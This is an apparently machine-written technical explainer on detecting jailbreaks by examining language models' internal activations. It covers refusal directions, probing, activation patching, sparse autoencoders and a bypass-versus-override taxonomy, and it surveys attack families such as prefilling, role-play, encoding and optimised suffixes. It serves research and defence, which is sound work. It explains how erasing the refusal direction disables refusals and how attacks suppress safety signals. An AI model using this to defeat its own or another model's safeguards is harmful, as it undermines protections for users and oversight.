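# Detecting jailbreaks that bypass a language model's safety behaviour by examining its internal computation

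## How a language model refuses, and how its internal computation is examined

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request that it would refuse if the user asked plainly. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, and a successful jailbreak gets around that training without changing the model itself. Most defences inspect the text of the prompt, the answer, or both. Other research inspects the model's activations, the numbers its components produce on the way from prompt to answer. Text can show that an attack worked, and activations may also show how, in particular whether the attack avoided the model's safety computation (a bypass) or defeated it directly (an override). The difference matters for defence because a monitor that looks for signs of harm inside the model will miss any attack that erases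 those signs.

### From a request to the first word of the reply

Suppose a user asks a chat model for instructions on breaking into a house. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and places them inside the chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's message ends and where the reply should begin. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes an adjustment and adds it on, and the running total is the residual stream. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at token $i$ on entry to layer $l$:

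$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The Attn term comes from the layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token, then copies a transformed version of those tokens' vectors to the current position $i$. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write its output as $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The MLP term comes from the feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector on its own. A word early in the request can therefore influence the reply only if some head carries information about it forward. Because every component adds its output to the stream, researchers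 can ask how much of the total came from any one of them.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. It samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

The most important step for refusal is at the end of the template, just before the reply starts. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model without a separate reasoning stage can't deliberate first, because its first token is already part of the answer. For harmful requests, that token is also highly predictable. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize"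 in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

How a reply begins strongly affects whether the rest of it is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when they started safety-trained models' replies with progressively longer openings from a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the predictions of trained and base models token by token along harmful answers, and found that the two differed mainly over the first few tokens. They attribute this to the training examples, whose writers do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so training does little to change what the model predicts after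 the opening.

Many studies therefore score only the first token as a proxy for the whole answer. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) collected pairs in which a model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken version. Both replies began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for a Llama model (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for a Gemma 2 model (5.5%), so the first word could not distinguish the refusal from the answer. These cases cluster in a few attack methods, and for those methods the first word is much less reliable than the averages suggest.

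Much of what researchers know about the internals of refusal comes from models with no reasoning stage, and it applies only partly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of thought per prompt and sampling five answers from each chain. With the chain fixed, the answers varied much less between refusal and compliance, so the outcome is at least partly determined while the model is writing its reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the written reasoning in one such model helps to maintain a refusal when researchers alter the activations.

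### Kinds of attack

Five families of attack recur in the literature:

- An optimised suffix is a string, often gibberish, that a search algorithm finds and appends to the request.
- A role-play template wraps the request in a fiction or persona to which the usual rules supposedly do not apply.
- Drift from a harmless topic spreads the attack over several turns, each a small step from the one before.
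- Forced opening words, or prefilling, supply the start of a compliant answer, which the model then continues.
- Encoded text hides the request in a cipher, a translation or a language that is rare in the training data.

Prefilling requires control over the reply as well as the prompt, which some interfaces offer and anyone running an open model has. It still works on fairly recent models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 49.6% with 5 to 25 forced tokens, which its defence reduces to 21.7%. Optimised suffixes exploit the same weakness indirectly. As Qi and colleagues note, the search for a suffix usually maximises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. The model then continues from that opening.

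### The refusal direction

If the outcome is largely settled by the end of the template, the residual stream there ought to differ between requests that the model will refuse and requests that it will answer. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), looked for the difference in about the simplest way possible. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests $H$, averaged them over a set of harmless requests $B$, and subtracted:

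$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$, the refusal direction. The product $\hat{r} \cdot h$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ points that way, and many later studies use it as their measure of the refusal signal. To erase the signal, researchers subtract that component:

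$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful requests produce (4, 4) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Erasing the direction changes the activation to (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which scores zero. Adding $r$ to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean, (5, 4).

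Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The public version of the code needs only 32 prompts of each kind to estimate the means. One weakness of the method is that erasure can move activations away from the values typical of harmless requests. In the example above, the harmless mean scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, but erasure sets every activation's score to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that nothing guarantees a meaningful activation after erasure, and reports a model that produced nonsense as a result.

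It is harder to say what the direction represents, because the harmful requests in the contrast are mostly the ones the model refuses. The subtraction therefore cannot separate a signal of harm from a signal of refusal. Some later work instead defines the contrast by whether the model refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, subtracts the mean for prompts the model did not refuse from the mean for prompts it refused.

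Later evidence weighs against the claim that only one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, and found cones of them. A cone here is every non-negative combination of a few perpendicular basis vectors, all of which control refusal when researchers add or erase them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, though many directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Erasing one direction at an early layer weakened perpendicular directions at later layers, so the directions were not independent. The team then trained for directions where erasing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and still found several. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, erasing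 four or more of these together made the model give harmful answers more often than erasing the original direction did.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the eleven had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. Removing a direction showed the differences more clearly. With the safety direction removed, refusal rates were still roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the categories unrelated to safety.

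The single direction is thus a convenient tool for studying refusal, but an incomplete description of it. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of their independent directions, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attack can evidently work through directions that the original measurement does not track, so a steady score on the original direction does not prove that the rest of the refusal mechanism is intact.

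### Readable signals and used signals

The most common tool for examining activations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether a request is harmful. It is also the weakest tool, because a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not whether the model uses it.

Suppose that, for the four activations in the earlier example, the rest of the model computes its refusal logit as twice the second coordinate and does not use the first. A probe that uses only the first coordinate, with a threshold of 3.5, still separates the harmful requests (4 and 6) from the harmless ones (1 and 3) without error, even though that coordinate has no effect on the output.

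*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template. When the model answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, its activations at the end of the instruction were similar to those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they were similar to those for harmless requests that the model accepts. The harmfulness of these requests could therefore be detected from the activations at the end of the instruction, even though the model complied.

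Clusters alone could mislead, so the team also altered the model's internal representations directly. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, so that a harmful request should get an affirmative reply instead of the usual negative one. Shifting the representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The harm signal therefore influences the output in some settings, and increasing it can also produce refusals, but its presence does not guarantee a refusal.

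Unlike probing, attribution estimates how much each token or component contributed to an output. A standard method multiplies an activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. In the example, the gradient of the refusal logit is (0, 2), so the activation (6, 4) gets attributions of 0 and 8, and the first is correctly zero because that coordinate doesn't affect the logit. But a gradient describes only small changes. If the model capped the refusal logit at 5, a small change to the second coordinate would have no effect, so its attribution would be zero, even though setting that coordinate to zero would reduce the logit from 5 to 0.

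Kumar and Ahuja used a closely related measure, the gradient times the difference between two activations, to predict the effects of 28,000 individual changes inside a Llama model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.809 with the measured effects, and errors were largest in layer 3, the earliest layer they examined. The predictions are accurate enough to shortlist candidates but not accurate enough to establish a causal claim about any one of them.

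In ablation, researchers measure a component's effect directly by removing it, or setting it to zero, and seeing what changes. Erasing the refusal direction is an ablation of one component of the residual stream. Zero is an arbitrary value, often far from anything the model normally computes, and a model can fail for that reason alone. Replacing an activation with its average over a dataset is less disruptive. Ablation can also make an important attention head look minor, because other heads may compensate for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes these backup heads and cites a case in which they made up for about 70% of what was lost. Sound studies add a control, such as removing random components or directions of the same size.

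Activation patching gives the strongest evidence of the four because it replaces activations with values the model produced on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, researchers run a model on a sentence about the location of the Louvre and save its activations. They then run it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, overwrite one component with the saved values, and check whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The two sentences share everything else, including the language and the kind of question, so the result concerns only the landmark. For a jailbreak, the natural pair is the plain request and the same request inside the attack, but the two differ in length, so researchers must decide which tokens correspond.

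Copying activations from the refused run into the jailbroken run tests which ones are sufficient to restore refusal, while copying in the other direction tests which are necessary to keep it. Suppose refusal requires both a harm signal and a signal that the text is an instruction to carry out, and an attack has disturbed both. Restoring only one signal in the jailbroken run would not bring refusal back, which could suggest that neither matters, but corrupting either one in the refused run would break refusal and show that both do. If either signal were enough by itself, restoring one would bring refusal back and corrupting one would not break it, so only the restoring test would identify them.

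An activation from a late layer carries the results of every earlier layer, so copying it may restore refusal without showing where the attack took effect. Zhang and Nanda also showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), using models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choices of how to corrupt the input and how to score the output can change the conclusion.

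### Splitting activations into features

All of these tools need something to act on, and the raw numbers in an activation are a poor choice, since a single number usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

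$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The function $\phi$ sets weak features to zero, and training balances accurate reconstruction against the number of active features. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, so researchers can add that direction, erase it or patch along it. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Joad and colleagues used this method to explain why their eleven directions behaved similarly. The categories share a core of features that are active on most refusals, while other features are specific to one kind or style of refusal.

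A transcoder has the same sparse form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes, while a sparse autoencoder's features describe the model's state at one point. Researchers can replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders to trace how features influence one another, and they map these influences in attribution graphs.

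Both methods leave some of the original activation unexplained, and the names given to features are interpretations that can be wrong. Kumar and Ahuja found the early-layer features of their Llama model slow to interpret and easy to misread.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. It depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4, Kumar and Ahuja used an automatic grader from the HarmBench benchmark, and some studies only search the reply for stock refusal phrases. Small differences in the rate between papers may therefore be due more to the choice of judge than to the attack.

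A detector usually gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. This differs from the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model itself declines. When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day, a detector that catches every attack at a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,100 alarms a day, of which 100 are real attacks.

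AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless inputs score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely at a false positive rate of 1%.

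A detector can also achieve a high AUROC by relying on the wrong cue. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that scores on data resembling the training set are often misleading, because a direction can pick up wording or structure instead of meaning. Jailbreak detectors are prone to this error because attack prompts tend to be longer and more oddly formatted than ordinary ones. A detector that has learned only these features will score well on the attacks but mistake harmless requests with the same features for jailbreaks.

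## Four ways an attack can defeat refusal

In a simple account, refusal has three steps: the model detects that a request is harmful, a refusal signal forms, and that signal competes with the model's tendency to comply. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) proposed an early version of this account, in which early layers separate malicious inputs from normal ones using concepts learned in pre-training. Middle layers, shaped by safety training, link that separation to a rough guess at the reply, positive or negative, and later layers refine the guess into opening words. The paper concluded that jailbreaks often leave the early separation intact but disrupt its link to the middle layers.

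An attack can break the chain in four ways, two of them forms of bypass and two of override:

- **Unregistered harm (bypass).** The model does not register the request as harmful, so no refusal signal forms.
- **Disconnection (bypass).** The model registers the harm, but this information never reaches the components that would produce a refusal signal. Nothing pushes against refusal.
- **Suppression (override).** The harm signal contributes to refusal as usual, but the attack pushes the refusal signal back down.
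- **Outweighing (override).** The refusal signal forms at its usual strength, and the attack adds a stronger push to comply, possibly through circuits that specifically favour compliance.

Researchers use the words "bypass" and "override" loosely. Kumar and Ahuja, for example, define a jailbreak as any request that bypasses refusal, whatever happens inside the model. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, writes that forced opening words override the harm signal, but concludes that they work mainly through a model's ordinary tendency to continue text. The four definitions above are a convention for comparing results, and none of these papers uses them.

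### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses whenever a total score is above zero. Let $h$ be the strength of the harm signal, $w$ the strength of its connection to refusal, $s$ the amount by which an attack suppresses the refusal signal, and $c$ the push to comply. Then:

$$\text{total} = (wh - s) - c$$

The part in brackets is the refusal signal. For the plain request, let $h = 3$, $w = 1$, $s = 0$ and $c = 1$. Refusal scores +3 and compliance −1, so the total is +2 and the model refuses. Each type of attack changes one number and brings the total to −1:

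- Unregistered harm sets $h$ to 0, giving (0 − 0) − 1.
- Disconnection sets $w$ to 0, which also gives (0 − 0) − 1.
- Suppression sets $s$ to 3, giving (3 − 3) − 1.
- Outweighing sets $c$ to 4, giving (3 − 0) − 4.

The attacks produce identical outputs but different internal signals. The table shows the value of each signal under each attack, and what the model does if researchers reset one signal to its value on the plain request and leave the rest of the attack in place.

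| Attack type | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Compliance signal | Harm restored | Refusal restored | Compliance restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3 | +3 | −1 | – | – | – |
| Unregistered harm | 0 | 0 | −1 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| Disconnection | 3 | 0 | −1 | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| Suppression | 3 | 0 | −1 | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| Outweighing | 3 | +3 | −4 | Complies | Complies | Refuses |

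A monitor that reads the harm signal would catch every type of attack except unregistered harm, while one that checks for a missing refusal signal would catch all but outweighing.

Real attacks may combine several changes. With $h = 2$, $s = 1$ and $c = 2$, the total is again −1. The changes to the harm and compliance signals both contributed to the attack's success, but restoring only one signal brings the total to 0, which is not enough for refusal.

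### Telling disconnection from suppression

The rows for disconnection and suppression are the same. In both cases, a probe detects a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, and restoring the refusal signal brings back refusal. Telling them apart requires evidence about why the refusal signal is weak.

Attribution can supply some of this information, because researchers can calculate how much each token that an attention head reads adds to or subtracts from the refusal signal. In the example, the request contributes +3 and the attack text −3 under suppression, while both contribute 0 under disconnection.

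Another test strengthens the harm signal beyond its normal value. If $h$ rises from 3 to 6, the total under suppression becomes (6 − 3) − 1 = +2 and the model refuses. Under disconnection the total stays at −1, because the harm signal has no effect on refusal. This test assumes that the attack subtracts a fixed amount. An attack that scaled the refusal signal down to zero would be mathematically the same as a broken connection.

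Suppression can be distinguished from disconnection by keeping a head's attention weights fixed and deleting only what the head copies from the attack tokens. The refusal signal then recovers under suppression but not under disconnection. Preventing the model from attending to the attack text is less informative, because refusal may recover in both cases. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attack tokens can disconnect the request by drawing weight away from it, without contributing anything against refusal. Blocking those tokens returns the weight to the request.

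Role-play attacks show how hard the two are to separate in practice. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and measured the difference between their average activations. They then scored how much of this difference remained when the requests were put in a role-play wrapper, with 1 meaning that the wrapper left it at full strength. In the late layers of three models, when role-play turned a refusal into a non-refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, the score over those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

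Adding the missing difference back at the template tokens restored refusal, in some settings for every request, but the team tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the difference. The result fits two of the table's categories, disconnection and suppression, equally well. In further experiments on one Llama model, Chowdhury and colleagues found attention heads and a feed-forward layer that influence the outcome, but they did not identify a pathway between the harm signal and refusal. For two of the three models, the role-play prompts also lacked a system message that the plain requests had, so the role-play wrapper may not account for the whole change.

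Attacks that force the opening words of a model's reply allow a sharper test of whether the model registers the harm in a request. The forced words come after the request, and a model's activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so the attack cannot alter the harm signal in the prompt. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kwon's harm probe gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered under attack and 0.055 to benign requests, which rules out a failure to register harm as the reason the attack worked.

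Kwon then used a weaker opening, and the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. The strength of the harm signal predicted which requests it refused, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer. The signal would not predict refusal if the attack had completely disconnected the two, but under suppression or outweighing, a strong enough harm signal can still cause a refusal. The evidence is modest because there were only 70 requests, which also differed in topic and severity.

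A comparison with a base model suggests that the forced words outweigh refusal. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the forced words, the safety-trained model's refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens gave a refusal rate of 1%. In the base model, the same intervention reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The base model has no trained refusal to suppress, so the forced words must also push directly towards the harmful continuation.

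The safety-trained model could still have lost refusal signal. Kwon added the average difference between refused and attacked runs to the activations early in the reply. This restored refusal for 74% of requests not used to estimate the difference, while a random change of the same size restored none. But the difference covers the whole activation, so adding it could have restored the refusal signal, removed the push to comply, or both.

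### Evidence that harm and refusal are separate

Disconnection is possible only if a model represents harm separately from refusal. The most direct evidence for this separation comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers first observed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the chat-template tokens that follow the user's instruction. Refusal therefore seemed to form at those tokens, after the model had read the whole request.

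The activations supported this. At the end of the instruction, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests, but at the end of the template they resembled refused harmful ones. The accepted harmful requests described earlier showed the reverse pattern. Among the nearby tokens the team examined, only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of request by harmfulness in every model.

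The team also considered another reading, in which activations at the end of the template still represent harm but the model has misjudged these requests by that point. The steering test described earlier, which asks the model whether a request could cause harm, addresses this possibility. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No" for harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also ran the test on harmful requests, where the correct answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction thus favoured "No" whether or not the request was harmful, as a push towards negative words would.

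In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is a proper answer to the question, not a refusal. The authors replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words models use to refuse. The experiment therefore separates a judgement of harm from a tendency to produce refusal words, but does not show that the model makes a further internal decision to decline.

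The angle between the two directions is weaker evidence than the steering tests. The cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, but the angle also depends on how researchers extract the directions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two directions calculated from harmful and benign prompts at the same layer. One used the largest value of each number in the activations across the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last token's activations. The directions were about 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from benign prompts well even when applied to activations computed the other way, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

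For a related reason, Kwon withdrew the conclusion that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The conclusion was based on an early analysis that found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction. The data included many harmless prompts with alarming words, and the refusal direction partly reflected that vocabulary. A later test varied harm and vocabulary separately. The model refused 59% of the harmless prompts with alarming words, and it refused every harmful request with or without them.

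Researchers can avoid this problem by removing refusal and checking whether the harm signal remains. Llorente-Saguer studied 12 small models from four families, including versions from which other developers had erased the refusal direction. Harm was almost as detectable in these versions, with AUROCs within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harm signal. Both results show that a model can keep information about harm after it stops refusing.

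The same study found that the refusal signal was generally low for jailbreaks, while the harm signal stayed high for some attacks. It describes these attacks as suppressing refusal. However, it measured whether each prompt's activations were closer to those of refused or accepted requests, and disconnection would produce the same result.

### How different attacks change the two signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harm and refusal directions layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with no comparable peak in the middle. Researchers who examine only one layer could therefore find one combined signal or two separate ones, depending on the layer.

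The team then measured three attacks on Llama at layer 27, just before the reply:

- DAN, a persona prompt, left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. This fits disconnection or suppression.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, left both signals close to their values for benign prompts. This fits unregistered harm.
- PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, produced a negative harm signal but a positive refusal signal.

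PAIR does not fit the simple chain, in which refusal depends on harm, because the refusal signal in the worked example cannot be positive when $h$ is zero or negative. PAIR's rewrites may trigger refusal through some other feature and be outweighed by the push to comply, or the harm direction may miss the kind of harm in the rewritten requests. Projections onto two directions cannot distinguish between these explanations. The account of Qwen is also inconsistent, since one passage gives PAIR moderate to high values on both directions and another reports a negative harm signal in both models.

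Chua and colleagues also calculated harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. Along these directions, DAN and PAIR resembled ordinary harmful answers, and CodeAttack produced a weaker but visible harm signal. A model's internal computation can therefore register harm in the answer even if it did not register harm in the request. The term "unregistered harm" applies to a particular stage, so CodeAttack looks like unregistered harm before the reply and partly like disconnection during it.

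The team extended the analysis to Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, bringing the total to five model families. In each, the harm and refusal directions during the reply were distinct, and each was positively related to its counterpart in the prompt. Within the prompt, the two directions were most clearly separated in Llama and Gemma and least in Mistral and Qwen. The weak separation in Qwen fits poorly with the low cosines reported for it elsewhere in the paper. The team also chose each model's layer using a score that rewards separation, so the comparison shows that layers with this separation exist but doesn't show that they are typical.

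HARC is a training method that links the two signals, so that registering harm should lead to refusal. On Llama it reduced PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. The small effect on CodeAttack would be expected if the model doesn't register the harm, because there would be little harm signal to link to refusal. The larger effect on PAIR is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced PAIR's success rate to 4.7% without explicitly linking the signals, though it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

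These results suggest that no single explanation covers all jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja argue that even one attack strategy may work differently for different kinds of harmful request, so they look for a separate explanation of each successful attack.

### Why training leaves these weaknesses

An older classification deals with training rather than internal signals. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that attacks succeed for two reasons, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 using only prompts, without access to activations.

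Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe. An attack can set these aims against each other, for example by telling the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such a phrase. Replacing the phrase with a neutral greeting stopped GPT-4 from giving the harmful answers, so the attack depended on the phrase's wording as well as the instruction to begin with it.

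This explanation fits outweighing best, but it is also compatible with suppression. Wei and colleagues call an attack that forbids the usual phrases of a refusal "refusal suppression". The name refers to the instruction, not to a measured refusal signal. The internal signal might fall, or it might stay high while the model has no permitted words to express it.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training. A model may therefore be able to decode a request in an encoded form that safety training never included. The same output can then result from unregistered harm, in which the model follows the request without registering the harm, or from disconnection, in which it registers the harm but has never learned to refuse requests in that form.

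One attack can exploit both weaknesses. Wei and colleagues tested requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text characters, and sometimes asked for the answer in Base64 too. Encoding the request mattered more than encoding the answer, but doing both was by far the most effective. The researchers infer that the model's own partly decoded answer influences whether it refuses, as it does when an attack uses agreeable opening phrases.

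### Components and whole mechanisms

A serious objection to the four-way classification is that its answer may depend on how much of the model a researcher examines. Suppose two attention heads produce the refusal score of +3 in the worked example, one contributing +2 and the other +1. An attack reduces the first head's contribution to zero and increases the push to comply from 1 to 2, so the total is 1 − 2 = −1. A researcher who studies only the first head will report suppression, while one who studies only the second will find it working normally and report outweighing. In real models, attacks do silence some heads while others keep responding.

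The total fell by 3 points, 2 from the lost refusal signal and 1 from the stronger push to comply. Reporting both shares is more accurate than putting the whole mechanism in one category.

Finding that an attack silenced a component also does not show that the attack succeeded by silencing it. Kwon removed each of the 336 attention heads in a small Qwen model, one at a time, and no removal reduced the refusal rate. Refusal in that model did not depend on any single head, so finding a silenced head would explain little by itself about why an attack worked.

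The line between bypass and override can shift in the same way. If attack text draws a head's attention away from the harmful words, the head loses its input, which is disconnection. But if researchers count that head as part of the safety computation, the attack has interfered with that computation, which looks more like an override. A study can settle this for its own purposes by specifying in advance which components make up the refusal signal, which also makes the predictions in the table testable. Labels from studies that draw this boundary differently are not directly comparable, even for the same attack on the same model.

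## Attention heads that attacks silence and heads that keep responding

Yin and colleagues measured this kind of split in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one attention head at a time. They first observed that when a jailbreak succeeded, the model's middle layers still showed substantial activity along the refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They explain this by proposing that attacks suppress a small group of early heads while another group in the middle layers stays active. They conclude that attacks may bypass a model's safety training without breaking it. Their evidence for the suppression is fairly strong, but their measurements don't fully support that conclusion.

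### Tracing refusal back to individual heads

The team took the refusal direction from layer 14 in Llama-2 and layer 12 in Llama-3. A head in an earlier layer can still contribute to refusal if later heads turn what it writes into activity along that direction. To estimate this contribution, the team worked backwards through the two matrices that determine what a head copies. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from a token's vector, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the result into the residual stream. Both operations are linear, so any direction $r$ in a matrix's output has an exact counterpart in its input:

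$$(Wx) \cdot r = x \cdot (W^{\top} r)$$

Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a head computes $2x_1 + x_2$ from a token's vector and writes the result into the first coordinate of the residual stream. For a token with the vector (1, 3), the head writes (5, 0), which contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 to refusal. We can get the same answer by working backwards. The refusal direction corresponds to 0.6 × (2, 1) = (1.2, 0.6) in the head's input, and the dot product of this with the token's vector is 1.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.

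Repeating this step down to layer 0 gives each head $h$ in each layer $l$ its own version of the direction:

$$r_v^{(l,h)} = (W_O^{(l,h)})^{\top} r^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h (W_V^{(l,h)})^{\top} r_v^{(l,h)}$$

A head's score for a prompt is the product of $r_v^{(l,h)}$ and the values the head has gathered at the end of the instruction, before $W_O$ acts on them. A high score means the head's output should favour refusal.

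The calculation is exact for a single head but approximate for the full chain, because it leaves out the feed-forward layers and the rescaling between layers. The published algorithm also counts only routes that pass through a head in every later layer, so it omits the direct route, in which a head's output stays in the residual stream. These approximations matter most for the earliest heads, which are furthest from the refusal direction and central to the paper's main result.

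### Sorting heads by their response to attacks

Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those that made the model answer a request it had refused when asked plainly. This left 378 pairs of plain and attacked requests for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. The attacks included optimised suffixes, automatically rewritten requests and many-shot prompts, which fill a long context with examples of compliance.

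For each head, the team estimated how its scores were distributed over harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and successful attacks. They compared any two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ by their overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. Suppose 90% of a head's scores are high and 10% are low for plain harmful requests, but 20% are high and 80% are low under attack. The overlap is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

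A head entered the classification only if its scores for plain harmful requests and harmless prompts had an overlap below 0.5. The team then compared its scores for plain harmful requests and attacks:

- Stable heads, which the paper calls "harmful-salient", had an overlap above 0.5, so attacks changed their scores relatively little.
- Compromised heads had an overlap below 0.5 and a lower average score under attack.
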